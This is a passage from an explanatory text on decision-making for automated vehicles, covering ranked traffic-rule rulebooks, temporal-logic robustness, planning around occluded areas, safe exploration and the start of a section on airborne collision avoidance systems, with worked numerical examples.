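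The choice of score matters most when the car has to break the rule. If a speed-limit rule scores 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above it, a car that must speed gets the same score at 50 km/h as at 90. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that cannot avoid an impact still brakes hard, which Uber's test car in Tempe did not do.

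The priority order is a pre-order, which means that if rule A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. It does not have to rank every pair, so two rules can be

- comparable, when one ranks higher, such as avoiding a pedestrian over staying in lane
- equivalent, when both have the same rank, such as keeping clear of vehicles on the left and on the right
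- incomparable, when nobody has said which matters more.

The order on rules produces an order on outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks by more, there is a higher-ranked rule that y breaks by more. When all the rules are ranked in a single line without ties, this gives the lexicographic order.

Designers can start from a basic rulebook for all countries and adapt it to each one. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change never reverse a preference the earlier version had settled: ranking two rules that were not ranked against each other, merging equivalent rules by adding their scores with positive weights, and adding a new rule below all the others. A new rule added higher up could reverse earlier preferences.

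### Writing a rule as a formula

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for exact statements about quantities that change over time. Its main operators are G, for "always", and F, for "eventually". If d(t) is the car's distance from a pedestrian in metres, and s(t) is how far it has travelled, then

G_[0,10] (d(t) ≥ 1.5)

requires the car to stay at least 1.5 metres from the pedestrian for the next 10 seconds, and

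F_[0,10] (s(t) ≥ 40)

requires it to get at least 40 metres down the road at some point in that time.

Every formula has a robustness value, the margin by which the car keeps or breaks the rule. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) sets out how to compute it. For a simple condition such as d ≥ 1.5, the value is d − 1.5. For "always", it is the smallest margin in the period, and for "eventually", the largest. For two conditions joined by "and", it is the smaller of their values, and for "or", the larger. "Not" reverses the sign. If the car's closest distance to the pedestrian is 0.9 metres, its robustness on the first rule is −0.6, however far away it was the rest of the time.

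This focus on the worst moment can mislead, because a car that passes one pedestrian at 0.9 metres gets the same value as a car that passes ten at that distance. "And" can also compare metres with metres per second, so the result depends on the units. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) adjusts some scores for such reasons. When a car leaves the road, its score starts from the area of the car that is out of bounds. That area stops growing once the whole car is off the road, so the score also includes the square of the car's distance from the edge.

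### A pedestrian beside a parked car

Suppose a person is unloading a parked car on a narrow two-way street, and an automated car approaches from behind. It has to stay at least 1.5 metres from the person, keep to its own side of the centre line, and get 40 metres down the road within 10 seconds. Its planner has found three trajectories. The table gives their robustness in metres, and the violation score is the size of any negative value.

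| Trajectory | Clearance | Centre line | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass too close | −0.6 | +0.2 | +10 |
| Cross the line slightly | +0.1 | −0.5 | +5 |
| Stop and wait | +3.5 | +0.4 | −25 |

Each trajectory breaks one rule, so the order of the rules decides between them.

| Order of rules, highest first | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| clearance, centre line, progress | stop and wait | cross the line | pass too close |
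| clearance, progress, centre line | cross the line | stop and wait | pass too close |

Under the first order the car waits, because waiting breaks only the lowest rule. Ten seconds later it faces the same choice and waits again, so it will not move until the person does. Swapping clearance and the centre line changes nothing, since waiting breaks neither rule. Moving progress up one place in the first order sends the car round the person, though a rule against collisions at the top would still hold it back while another vehicle was coming the other way. If progress ranked first, the centre line second and clearance third, the car would squeeze past the person at 0.9 metres.

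Censi and colleagues put progress and comfort at the bottom of their sample rulebook for a taxi. But in their example of a car that meets an obstacle, the top rule forbids getting stuck behind it, and only route length is at the bottom. They tested two versions of this rulebook with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle. The planner crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room when clearance ranked above lane keeping, but stayed in its lane and passed too close when the order was reversed.

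### How a planner finds the best trajectory

The planner can rank three candidates by sorting a short table, but a real car has a practically endless choice of trajectories, and often none of them obeys every rule. Minimum-violation planning looks for the trajectory that breaks them least. The nuTonomy cars do this by searching a graph of possible movements.

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) instead relaxes rules from the lowest priority up. The software first looks for a trajectory that keeps every rule, using control barrier functions as constraints. If it finds none, it lets the car break the lowest group of rules, then only the second lowest, then both, then only the third lowest, and so on. It stops at the first combination that works and keeps the breaches small. The car's physical limits stay fixed. In the street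 example, the car waits if progress is relaxed first and goes round if the centre line is relaxed first. Three groups give at most eight combinations to try, but twelve give up to 4,096.

Another method solves the problem level by level. It finds the lowest possible score on the top rule, then the lowest score on the second rule among trajectories that do no worse on the first, and so on down. Each level caps the scores on the rules above it, as a risk budget caps risk. But most solvers improve a starting guess in small steps and can get stuck at a poor solution. If this happens on a high rule, the lower rules cannot help the solver find a better solution, because the method ignores them at that stage.

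A weighted sum considers all the rules at once, but it permits trades that the ranking forbids. If clearance has a weight of 1,000 in the street example and progress a weight of 1, the car will cut the clearance by up to 2.5 centimetres to avoid waiting. Larger weights shrink the breach but never remove it. No single score can reproduce a lexicographic order on two continuous quantities, because each possible clearance would need its own interval on the number line to hold all the values of progress, and the line cannot fit that many intervals without overlap.

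*Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) approximates the ranking with weights that move apart as the solver runs. Its five rules have the weights λ⁴, λ³, λ², λ and 1, where λ = (k + 1)^(1/8) after k steps. The weights start out nearly equal, so the lower rules can influence the search early on. If the weights spread too fast, the solver can miss the best solution. In a simple test problem with 10,000 random starting points, the slowest schedule reached the best solution from every point, while weights that grew by 10% per step reached it from only 2.5% of them.

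The researchers compared lexicographic descent with the level-by-level method in simulations built from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. In 150 ordinary scenarios the two methods tied 117 times, but lexicographic descent had lower average violations on all five rules. In two scenarios the level-by-level planner left the road and stopped. The researchers then built a harder scene, in which a vehicle cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam while the next lane is free. Arriving on time ranked above staying in lane, so the car should have changed lanes. The level-by-level planner stayed in the queue in all 15 variants. Lexicographic descent changed lanes in 14 and did better by the ranking in 13.

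In one of the other two variants, the car briefly exceeded the speed limit, and in the other it ended up on the shoulder, breaking the second-highest rule. The weights may explain these violations, because they enforce the ranking exactly only if the solver runs forever. After the 480 steps it takes for each plan, λ is only about 2.2, so the top rule weighs 22 times as much as the bottom one but only slightly more than twice as much as the next. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car.

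### When a tiny gain outweighs everything else

Under a strict ranking, no gain on a lower rule can justify even a slightly worse result on a higher one. Suppose two trajectories both pass too close to a pedestrian, one falling short of the required clearance by 30 centimetres and the other by 31, and the first takes two minutes longer. The car must choose the first, and would have to even if the delay were two hours. The problem is worse if the top rule scores the probability of injury. Almost any two trajectories differ slightly in risk, so the lower rules would almost never affect the choice, and the car would rarely have a reason to drive at all.

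Xiao and colleagues met this problem when they used their method to judge finished trajectories. A trajectory fails if the software can find a better one, even one that is only slightly better. They warn that this test might fail far too many trajectories, and suggest a third verdict, "Provisional Pass", for those that need a closer look.

Thresholds are the usual remedy. In the street example, gaps of 1.6 metres and 5 metres both score zero on clearance, so progress determines the choice between them. The top rule could likewise score zero for any risk below one in a billion. But that threshold is a risk budget, and somebody has to choose its size. It also doesn't help when every option exceeds it.

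Small differences can also be treated as ties, but this can leave the planner with no best option. Suppose it ignores differences in clearance of less than 10 centimetres, and three trajectories fall short on clearance by 30, 38 and 46 centimetres, with delays of 20, 10 and 0 seconds. The second beats the first because they tie on clearance and it is faster. The third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third, because their clearances differ by 16 centimetres, which is over the limit. Fixed bands, such as 30 to 40 and 40 to 50 centimetres, avoid this cycle and make the second trajectory the winner, but they treat shortfalls of 39.9 and 40.1 centimetres as different.

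Designers can also put rules of similar importance in one equivalence class. Xiao and colleagues do this with lane keeping and the speed limit, and compare trajectories by their worst violation score in the class. In their example, a car can pass a parked vehicle in three ways. One breaks the higher-ranked clearance rule, so it ranks last. The other two have worst scores of 0.1 and 0.4, so the one with 0.1 is chosen. This requires a common scale from 0 to 1, and the choice of scale determines how much speeding is as bad as a metre over the line. The scale therefore acts as a weight, but only within the class, so speeding can never be traded against a collision.

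A partial order leaves some pairs of rules unranked. If clearance and the centre line were unranked relative to each other in the street example but both ranked above progress, waiting would still be the best of the three trajectories. If progress ranked above both, the rulebook would eliminate waiting but leave the two ways past unranked. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage because a regulator can specify only the priorities it cares about. The car still has to follow one trajectory, so in their scheme the developers fill in the missing priorities. A ranking therefore works best between groups of rules that differ greatly in importance and have sensible thresholds, with ordinary weights inside each group.

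### Priorities that change with the situation

Even a good ranking may suit some situations and not others. Chang and colleagues describe two real cars that left their lanes. A Waymo car swerved, almost into oncoming traffic, to avoid a rider who had fallen off a scooter. A Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret the Tesla's move as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Few people would want comfort ranked that high on a busy road.

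ScenicRules, a benchmark by Chang and colleagues, contains 19 rules, which allow more than 10^35 priority orders. To make the choice manageable, the benchmark sorts the rules into seven groups, including safety-critical rules, road compliance, progress and comfort, and lets users reorder whole groups. For an ambulance on call, progress may rank above keeping to the correct side of the road. In dense traffic, being predictable matters more because hesitation confuses other drivers. A car with weak brakes needs to give higher priority to keeping its distance.

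The tests covered two simple driving programs, one that follows a preset path and one trained by trial and error. The programs drove through 200 everyday scenes and 27 near-accidents, each in 30 variations. The near-accidents were reconstructed from Californian collision reports with the help of a language model. Depending on the program and the type of scene, 77% to 99% of runs broke at least one rule, though the rule could be a minor one.

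A second measure accounts for rank by adding 2^m for each broken rule, where m is the number of rules below it. In a strict ranking, the rules are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on from the bottom up, so breaking one rule is always worse than breaking all the lower ones together. On a scale from 0 to 1, both programs averaged about 0.13 in everyday scenes without pedestrians or cyclists. In near-accidents, also without pedestrians or cyclists, the path-following program averaged 0.47 and the trained one 0.25. The measure counts only whether a car broke a rule, so a light touch adds as much as a fatal crash at full speed.

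Wu and Lyu reject fixed rankings because such rankings ignore context. They focus on controllers that freeze when rules conflict, citing reports of driverless cars blocking ambulances in San Francisco and Austin. The first stage of their method splits the rules into hard and negotiable ones, and finds the smallest total breach of the negotiable rules that leaves the car at least one possible action. The second stage allows a slightly larger total breach and looks for the Pareto front of the risks to each person or vehicle nearby. Each risk is the probability of a collision times its severity times a vulnerability factor, which is 0.91 for a pedestrian, 0.40 for a car and 0.30 for an ambulance. The car then picks the option on the front that is closest to what its ordinary controller would have done.

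In one of two simulated cases, the car is waiting at a red light when an out-of-control vehicle speeds towards it from behind. With the first stage alone, the car moves just over the edge of the emergency lane, which is the smallest breach of the traffic rules but leaves it in danger. With the second stage, it accelerates and moves further into the lane, which breaks the rules further to lower the risk of a crash. In the other case, an ambulance is close behind and a pedestrian steps out in front, so the car slows smoothly while steering gradually to the left.

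These two cases show how the method behaves but are too few to show how often it would prevent a crash. The method also still has to set priorities. In both cases, its only hard rule is to stay on the drivable surface, so it may breach the safe distance from the pedestrian. The first stage adds up all breaches with equal weight, so coming a metre too close to a person counts the same as going a metre into the emergency lane. The second stage corrects for this only as far as its risk estimates and vulnerability factors are right.

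### Who should set the order?

The nuTonomy cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, down to not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen ranked groups. They consider every priority open to debate except putting human safety first. They think the priorities that concern safety and liability should come from national or global regulation after an informed public debate, not from engineers. Manufacturers would settle the rest.

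In one of their own experiments, the researchers gave a planner input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid a collision. At 8 m/s² it would have stopped within 6 metres. When its only rule was to minimise impact speed, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. The researchers then ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above reducing impact speed, which is how a rulebook can include RSS. The planner now kept the car in its lane, where it hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road. This ranking protects the manufacturer from blame but makes the impact harder, so a manufacturer should not be the only one to choose it.

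Evidence about which orders people accept is limited. Chang and colleagues used an existing dataset in which people had compared pairs of trajectories in 92 traffic scenes. Their basic order put safety-critical rules first, then road compliance, then rules that make traffic safer and smoother, then predictability, and finally precautions. It matched the majority's preference in 80.9% of pairs. A random forest, a statistical model trained on such judgements, reached 82.3%. The typical individual agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time, so there was little room for any fixed order to do better.

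When they chose a separate order for each scene, agreement rose to about 86%, which they take as confirmation that people's priorities depend on context. But part of the gain may be an artefact. With the safety-critical group fixed at the top, the other four groups can be arranged in 24 ways, and picking the best of these for each scene would raise agreement somewhat even if context made no difference.

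One scene does suggest a real effect. Several pedestrians walked up close to the car, and the basic order favoured a sudden move, such as a lane change, to give them more room, but most people preferred the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that people judged the car less harshly because the pedestrians had caused the lack of space. If so, the public may also care about fault, though probably not for the same reasons as a manufacturer.

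The dataset could not be used to test the rules on progress or comfort. Chang and colleagues argue that leaving them out did no harm, because these rules rank lowest and would only break ties. But that assumes people would rank progress last, which the study did not test. The study therefore provides no evidence on how long to wait before crossing the line, which was the most important choice in the parked-car example.

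The outcome depends on how the rules are worded as well as how they are ranked. In the basic version, the whole car has to stay on the correct side of the road. When Chang and colleagues applied this rule only to the car's centre, the preferred trajectory changed in 69 pairs and agreement fell from 81.0% to 79.0%. A regulator that fixed the ranking but let manufacturers define the rules would still leave them to decide many of the difficult cases.

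## When is it worth giving up time or margin to learn more?

A cost function or a ranking of rules compares trajectories by what the car knows at the time, but the trajectory also affects what the car will see next. In February 2024, a driverless Waymo car hit a cyclist at a junction in San Francisco because a delivery truck had hidden them from each other. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists this collision with two similar ones involving Waymo cars. All three caused only minor injuries. Engineers call the hidden area an occlusion. A car can often see into one sooner by slowing down or moving sideways, but it gives up time or room to do so.

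### What a look is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after an observation instead of before it, less the cost of observing. If C(a) is the cost of action a, o is what the car observes and c is the cost of looking, the value is

min over a of E[C(a)] − E[ min over a of E[C(a) | o] ] − c

The net value of looking is the expected cost of the best action without looking, minus the average cost of the best action after each possible observation, minus the cost of looking.

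Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone behind a parked van is about to step out. If they do, driving on causes a collision, which counts as a loss of 1,000 units. Slowing down always prevents the collision but counts as a loss of 5 units. Without a better view, the car should slow down, because driving on has an expected loss of 10 units. Now suppose that moving sideways first would reveal nine out of ten such people. The car would then slow down only if it saw someone, and its expected loss would fall from 5 units to about 1, nearly all of it from the people it still missed. The better view is therefore worth about 4 units, but moving sideways could add more than that to the expected loss if it brought the car close to an oncoming lorry.

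Information has value only if it can change a decision. If the look revealed only half of the hidden people, it would be worth nothing, because the remaining risk would justify slowing down even if the car saw no one.

### The blind corner

Suppose the van stands just before a crosswalk, and a person waiting there comes into view when the car is 20 metres away. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes gently at 2 m/s². To stop in time, its speed v must satisfy

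0.5 × v + v² / (2 × 2) ≤ 20

so it can go no faster than 8 m/s (29 km/h). If it moves sideways and the person comes into view at 30 metres, the limit rises to 10 m/s (36 km/h). The car then saves 2.5 seconds per 100 metres and can still stop just as gently. Looking serves both safety and speed.

The car can see the person sooner by passing farther from the van, but this reduces its lateral margin on the other side, where there may be oncoming traffic. If the person stands 4 metres beyond the van and half a metre farther from the traffic than the van's side, a camera that passes 2 metres from the van first sees them at 20 metres. To see them at 30 metres, it has to pass 3.25 metres from the van, which reduces the margin on the other side by 1.25 metres.

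Choosing movements for what they reveal is called active perception. Gilhuly, Sadeghi and Smith (2024), in *Estimating Visibility from Alternate Perspectives for Motion Planning with Occlusions*, built it into a planner in three steps. The software

1. finds the hidden places from which a pedestrian could reach the car's path in time
2. estimates what share of those places the car would see from each point in its lane
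3. rewards the planner for passing through points with a good view.

The planner was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, on streets with randomly placed parked cars. A separate safety controller slowed the car whenever a hidden pedestrian could have run into its path. On the more cluttered streets, with a target speed of 10 m/s, the car averaged 7.1 m/s and drove 0.9 metres closer to the centre of the road than its normal path. Two older methods averaged 6.3 and 6.5 m/s and moved over by 0.1 and 0.3 metres. The older methods penalised each parked car separately, so the penalties from the two sides of the street largely cancelled out. On more open streets, the planner had no advantage.

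The gain is plausible, but the method treats everything except the car and the hidden pedestrians as stationary. The tests therefore leave out oncoming traffic, the main reason not to move towards the centre. The reward only approximates the value of information, because it measures how much hidden space the car would see, not whether seeing it would change what the car does.

### Assuming the worst in every hidden area

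The most cautious approach puts an imaginary road user at the edge of every hidden area. The planner computes everywhere this person or vehicle could go at any permitted speed, and accepts only trajectories that avoid all those places. If the assumptions about speed and sensors hold, the car will not collide with a road user coming out of a hidden area.

The area to avoid grows quickly as an autonomous car plans further ahead. A hidden car that can travel at 15 m/s could be anywhere within 15 metres after one second and within 75 metres after five. A five-second plan must avoid all of that road, even though the autonomous car will see much of it within a second or two.

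Remembering earlier observations reduces the problem somewhat. Suppose a car can see both ends of a hidden stretch 15 metres long, and nothing has come out for three seconds. Any vehicle that was inside throughout must have averaged less than 5 m/s, so the planner no longer has to allow for a fast vehicle already inside.

Zhang and Fisac (2021), in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, went further by taking the car's future sight into account. They modelled driving as a game of pursuit in which a hidden opponent tries to cause a collision. While the opponent is hidden, the car has to commit to a trajectory without knowing where the opponent is. Once it sees the opponent, it can react. The planner therefore compares two sets at every moment of a proposed trajectory:

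- the hidden set, which contains every state the opponent could have reached without being seen
- the danger zone, which contains every state of the opponent from which the car could no longer escape.

Zhang and Fisac proved that the car can stay safe if and only if some trajectory keeps these sets apart. The car will see what the opponent does, so it doesn't need a single path that avoids everything the opponent might do.

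Tests in the CARLA driving simulator compared the new planner with a worst-case planner, which avoided everywhere a hidden vehicle could go. At a T-junction partly hidden by parked trucks, the worst-case planner always stopped and never entered. The new planner slowed down, then either accelerated through or stopped for a vehicle that came into view. When following a slow truck, the worst-case planner stayed behind it. The new planner dropped back to see past the truck, then moved out while keeping open the option of returning. It completed the overtaking in one run and pulled back in during another, when an oncoming vehicle appeared earlier.

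The comparison used a few staged scenes in which the car had perfect information about every visible vehicle. The theory covers only one hidden opponent at a time, and the car has to assume the worst about any others, as before. Still, the comparison shows that much of the earlier caution came from ignoring what the car would soon see rather than from the danger itself.

### Planning with beliefs about drivers

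Unlike a worst-case planner, a planner based on a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) accounts for how likely a hidden danger is, because it chooses actions using the probabilities it assigns to what it cannot observe, including a driver's intentions.

In the freeway simulations by Sunberg and Kochenderfer, one version of the planner kept 5,000 guesses about each nearby driver, each combining traits such as preferred speed, following distance and politeness. Every 0.75 seconds, the planner gave more weight to the guesses that had best predicted the driver's movement. It then ran 1,000 simulations of possible futures before choosing its next action.

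Sunberg and Kochenderfer also tested two shortcuts. The first treated the average guess about each driver's traits as certain, which made the car overconfident. The second considered all the guesses but assumed that every driver's traits would be fully known one step later. A planner built on that assumption never gives up anything to learn, because its plans assume the information will arrive anyway.

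The full planner clearly outperformed both shortcuts when drivers' traits were unrelated to one another. When all the traits depended on how aggressive a driver was, the car could infer the rest from a few observations, and both shortcuts did almost as well as the full planner. Sunberg and Kochenderfer note that the car could gather information in this task without giving up time or margin. The experiment therefore supports learning about drivers by watching them, but does not test whether a car should make that sacrifice to learn more.

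A car could give up some margin by edging towards the next lane to see how a driver there responds. Suppose timid drivers drop back 80% of the time and pushy ones 20%, and the car initially assigns both types equal probability. If the driver drops back, the probability that they are timid rises to 80%. But the manoeuvre may also take time or margin from the other driver, who may brake sharply if they misread it.

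Beliefs are less reliable for rare dangers. Someone might step out at only one blind corner in 10,000. If a planner simulates 1,000 random futures, there is about a 90% chance that none will include such a person, and the planner may then treat the corner as safe. Nyberg and colleagues criticise sampling-based planners for this, and Zhang and Fisac add that planning over beliefs generally gives no safety guarantee.

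### Keeping an emergency branch open

A contingency planner prepares two continuations of the same movement, an efficient one in case nobody appears and an emergency one that avoids a collision if somebody does. The emergency continuation can be uncomfortable because the car will rarely use it. At the blind corner with 20 metres of view, the 8 m/s limit was based on gentle braking even for a real pedestrian. At 10 m/s the car would have to brake at 3.3 m/s² to stop in time, which is less than passengers on a test track accepted when a pedestrian appeared unexpectedly. Braking at 8 m/s², it could stop from up to 14 m/s, though with no margin for a wet road or a late detection.

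Nyberg and colleagues' planner builds many possible trajectories in short segments. It keeps a segment only if the car would avoid all visible road users on their predicted paths and, at the segment's end, could still escape anything hidden road users might do. The planner then picks the trajectory with the lowest cost, assuming, for this comparison only, that no hidden road user emerges.

Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching the top of a hill, where its view shrinks from 50 to 15 metres. The car starts at 14 m/s, its preferred speed is 15 m/s, and its emergency branch brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. It needs about 25 metres to stop from 15 m/s, so it has to slow to roughly 11 m/s before its view shrinks to 15 metres. They compared three versions of the planner, both on an empty road and with a stationary vehicle beyond the crest.

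| Version | Before the crest | If the road is empty | If a vehicle is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden areas | stays close to its preferred speed | drives on | cannot stop in time |
| Ignores them, but has a safety filter | keeps its plan for 2 seconds, then brakes hard | accelerates sharply until the filter intervenes again | stops just in time |
| Plans with the filter in mind | slows down early | continues without an intervention | stops in time |

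The safety filter, which overrides unsafe commands, was enough to prevent the collision. But the main planner did not model the filter, so the car made an emergency stop for an empty road. Once the planner could predict the filter's response, it chose a speed at which the filter did not intervene. Adding a filter to an existing planner may therefore produce a safe car that brakes and accelerates needlessly. Avoiding this requires more computation, because the planner has to predict the filter's response along every trajectory it evaluates.

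The argument for the guarantee is the same as for fail-safe planning. It requires perfect detection within the field of view and a planner that does not underestimate where hidden road users could go. In practice, the researchers limit those places by assuming that people obey traffic rules. The simulated car could only change speed, and it was given the shape of the hill in advance. The result therefore shows how a filter and a planner can work against each other, but not how often they would do so in a city.

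### A faster way through a hidden junction

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, tested a contingency planner in heavier traffic. It models possible hidden vehicles travelling at up to 10 m/s and turns the resulting risk into speed limits for two trajectories. The exploration trajectory allows more risk so the car can make progress, while the fallback trajectory allows less. The two are identical for the first half second, so the car can delay choosing between them without a jolt. The planner repeats the calculation ten times a second.

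In the simulation, the car had to cross a junction where buildings and other vehicles blocked its view. A version of the planner that ignored hidden areas crashed. The table compares the full version with two older planners: Control-Tree, which also prepares branches, and ST-RHC, which is from the same group.

| Planner | Time to cross (s) | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average computing time (ms) |
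|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 12.5 | 4.68 | 1.64 | 24 |
| Control-Tree | 16.4 | 3.53 | 0.003 | 261 |
| ST-RHC | 17.9 | 3.11 | 0 | 43 |

None of these three planners caused a collision. The new one saved about 4 to 5 seconds, largely because it slowed down without stopping. Control-Tree also took more than 0.2 seconds to compute each plan, too long for a 0.1-second cycle.

It is less clear whether the two branches produced the saving. Zheng and colleagues varied how long the trajectories stayed identical, from 0.3 to 2 seconds, and the crossing took 12.5 seconds every time. They interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the speed limits produced most of the saving. Testing the same limits with only one trajectory would have helped to settle the question.

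The planner also ran on a wheeled robot 38 centimetres long, at a model junction with blocks at the corners. The robot slowed from about 0.5 to 0.3 m/s as it approached, then accelerated once it could see more. Planning took 27 milliseconds on average and never more than 45, so the method is fast enough for a small onboard computer. However, a motion-capture system supplied the positions of the robot and obstacles to within millimetres. A car would have to work out from its own sensors which areas are clear.

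Both contingency planners let a car keep moving where worst-case planning might stop it. Nyberg and colleagues require an escape from every permitted movement by a hidden road user, whereas Zheng and colleagues limit an estimated risk. Zheng and colleagues also assume that hidden vehicles stay in their lanes, and they acknowledge that pedestrians would make their risk estimates less reliable. No common test has compared these two planners with a belief-based one, so we can't tell from the crossing times which approach is best overall.

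### Learning by trial

A better view gives a car information about its surroundings, but a machine may also lack information about its own abilities. Suppose experience shows that a car can take a certain bend safely at 8 m/s. If the car never goes faster, experience will never show whether 12 m/s is also safe. A program that always picks the best action found so far can stay with a poor one forever, so it has to try some actions whose results are uncertain.

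Safe-exploration methods limit those trials to actions that the available evidence indicates are safe. A typical method

1. starts with a few settings that engineers already know to be safe
2. predicts the safety margin of untried settings, with an allowance for error
3. permits only settings whose worst plausible margin is still acceptable
4. tries a permitted setting that promises better performance or would teach it the most
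5. updates its predictions and repeats.

For the bend, let the safety margin be the car's distance from the edge of its lane, which must stay at or above 0.2 metres. Suppose engineers are sure that going 1 m/s faster never reduces the margin by more than 0.2 metres. If measurements are exact, the trials might go as follows:

| Speed tried (m/s) | Margin measured (m) | Highest speed now permitted (m/s) |
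|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 13 |

At 8 m/s the car has 0.6 metres more than it needs, so it can go up to 3 m/s faster even at the worst rate of loss. Each trial provides evidence for choosing the next. Many methods replace the fixed rate with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every untried setting. The margin of error grows with distance from earlier trials, so the method takes small steps where there is little data.

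Such methods can guarantee that, with a chosen probability such as 99%, no trial in the whole series will break the limit. But the guarantee depends on the assumption about how quickly safety can change, and tyres can lose grip suddenly. If the margin falls by a metre between 10 and 12 m/s, the table's rule still permits the trial at 12 m/s, and the car leaves its lane by 30 centimetres. The guarantee also fails if conditions change between trials, for example if it starts to rain.

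The method also may not find the best setting. A drone might fly well with either gentle or forceful corrections but shake until it crashes with anything in between. If it starts with gentle corrections, it cannot reach the forceful ones through a series of small, safe steps. Moving robots must also avoid states they can't return from, even if those states are harmless in themselves. For example, a drone that explores a valley has to keep enough charge to return.

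Engineers can let a learning program propose any action and use a safety filter to block the dangerous ones. But the filter needs a reliable model of the machine, which may be what the program is being trained to learn. A constrained Markov decision process instead caps the expected harm. That cap often applies only to the finished policy or to an average over many runs, so an individual trial can still cause harm.

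### Who bears the risk of a lesson?

The main objection to learning on public roads is that the people nearby have not agreed to take part. A passenger may accept a test ride, but the woman Uber's car killed in Tempe had no such choice. The benefits may also go to other people, such as future customers in another city.

Some of this risk may be worth accepting because what is learned from the trials can protect many more people than the trials endanger. Suppose a company makes a million trial manoeuvres, each with an added fatality risk of 1 in a billion, and what it learns reduces the risk of a billion ordinary trips by 1 in 10 billion each. The trials cause 0.001 expected deaths and prevent 0.1, so refusing to experiment would result in 0.099 more expected deaths.

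But the company has to estimate both figures before it has learned the lesson, and it has a commercial reason to be optimistic. The sum also doesn't justify a trial on a public road if a safer one would teach the same thing. A car can learn how hard it can brake on a closed track, or on an empty road with nobody behind it. It can learn much about other drivers from recordings. But it can learn some things only in real traffic, such as how drivers react when a driverless car edges out from behind a van.

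Too much caution has a drawback even there. A car that always waits for a very large gap collects almost no evidence about whether smaller gaps are safe, so the company can never learn from the car's own records that it waits too long. If the company later shortens the gap to satisfy impatient passengers, it will have little relevant experience. Small trials, with a supervisor on board and a limit agreed in advance with a public authority, would at least provide that experience before thousands of cars change their behaviour at once.

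## How do aircraft balance collision risk against needless alerts and fuel?

An airliner's collision-avoidance system must make the same kind of choice as a car that detects a doubtful obstacle. International rules require aircraft with more than 19 seats to carry such a system, currently the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the present rate of mid-air collisions for jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours. That is almost a hundred times lower than in 1970, although traffic has grown eightfold. TCAS contributed to this fall, as did better radar, air traffic control and training.

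TCAS first extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines. If they will soon pass too close, it calculates where a standard climb and a standard descent would lead, assuming the pilot reacts after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the weakest instruction that gives enough. In simulations, it cut collision risk by a factor of about 8 when only one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and both crews obeyed.

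Pilots do not always follow TCAS instructions. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended because a controller had told them to, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain that TCAS could have prevented the crash by reversing its advice to the second crew, but its rules did not allow that. TCAS also raises many needless alerts. About half of the alerts recorded around US airports came from aircraft deliberately passing 500 feet (152 metres) above or below each other in good visibility.

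Engineers found the rules hard to improve because each one affects many others. A small set of changes took nearly six years to develop and validate. In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore began formal research on a successor, ACAS X, in which a computer derives the rules from a list of penalties.

### States, alerts and costs

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. In ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, the state consists of

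- the difference in height between the aircraft
- the vertical speed of each aircraft
- the time until they are too close horizontally
- the previous alert.

A single number can represent all the horizontal motion because the alerts only concern climbing and descending. The alerts range from "do not climb" to "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" (7.6 m/s), which the system can later strengthen to 2,500 feet per minute. The system can also give no alert.

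In the transition model, the intruder accelerates randomly and the pilot takes a random time to react. If a pilot has a one in five chance of reacting each second, the average delay is five seconds, as in TCAS, but about one pilot in nine takes more than ten, so the logic allows for slow pilots as well as average ones.

The largest penalty is for a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. Katz and colleagues report that fewer than one in ten of these would be a real collision. There are smaller penalties for issuing an alert, strengthening it and reversing its direction.

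The ratio of the penalty for an alert to the penalty for a collision sets the threshold for alerting, much like the braking threshold in a car. Suppose a collision has a penalty of 1 and an alert has a penalty of 0.01. The system then alerts when doing so lowers the probability of collision by more than one percentage point. If an alert would reduce the probability from 3% to 1.5%, the expected penalty would fall from 0.03 to 0.025, so the system alerts. If it would reduce the probability only to 2.5%, the expected penalty would rise to 0.035, so the system does not alert.

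### Working backwards from a collision

The system can also alert later, so the comparison has to include what might happen next. For state s and action a, the expected cost is

J(s, a) = C(s, a) + sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × min over a′ of J(s′, a′)

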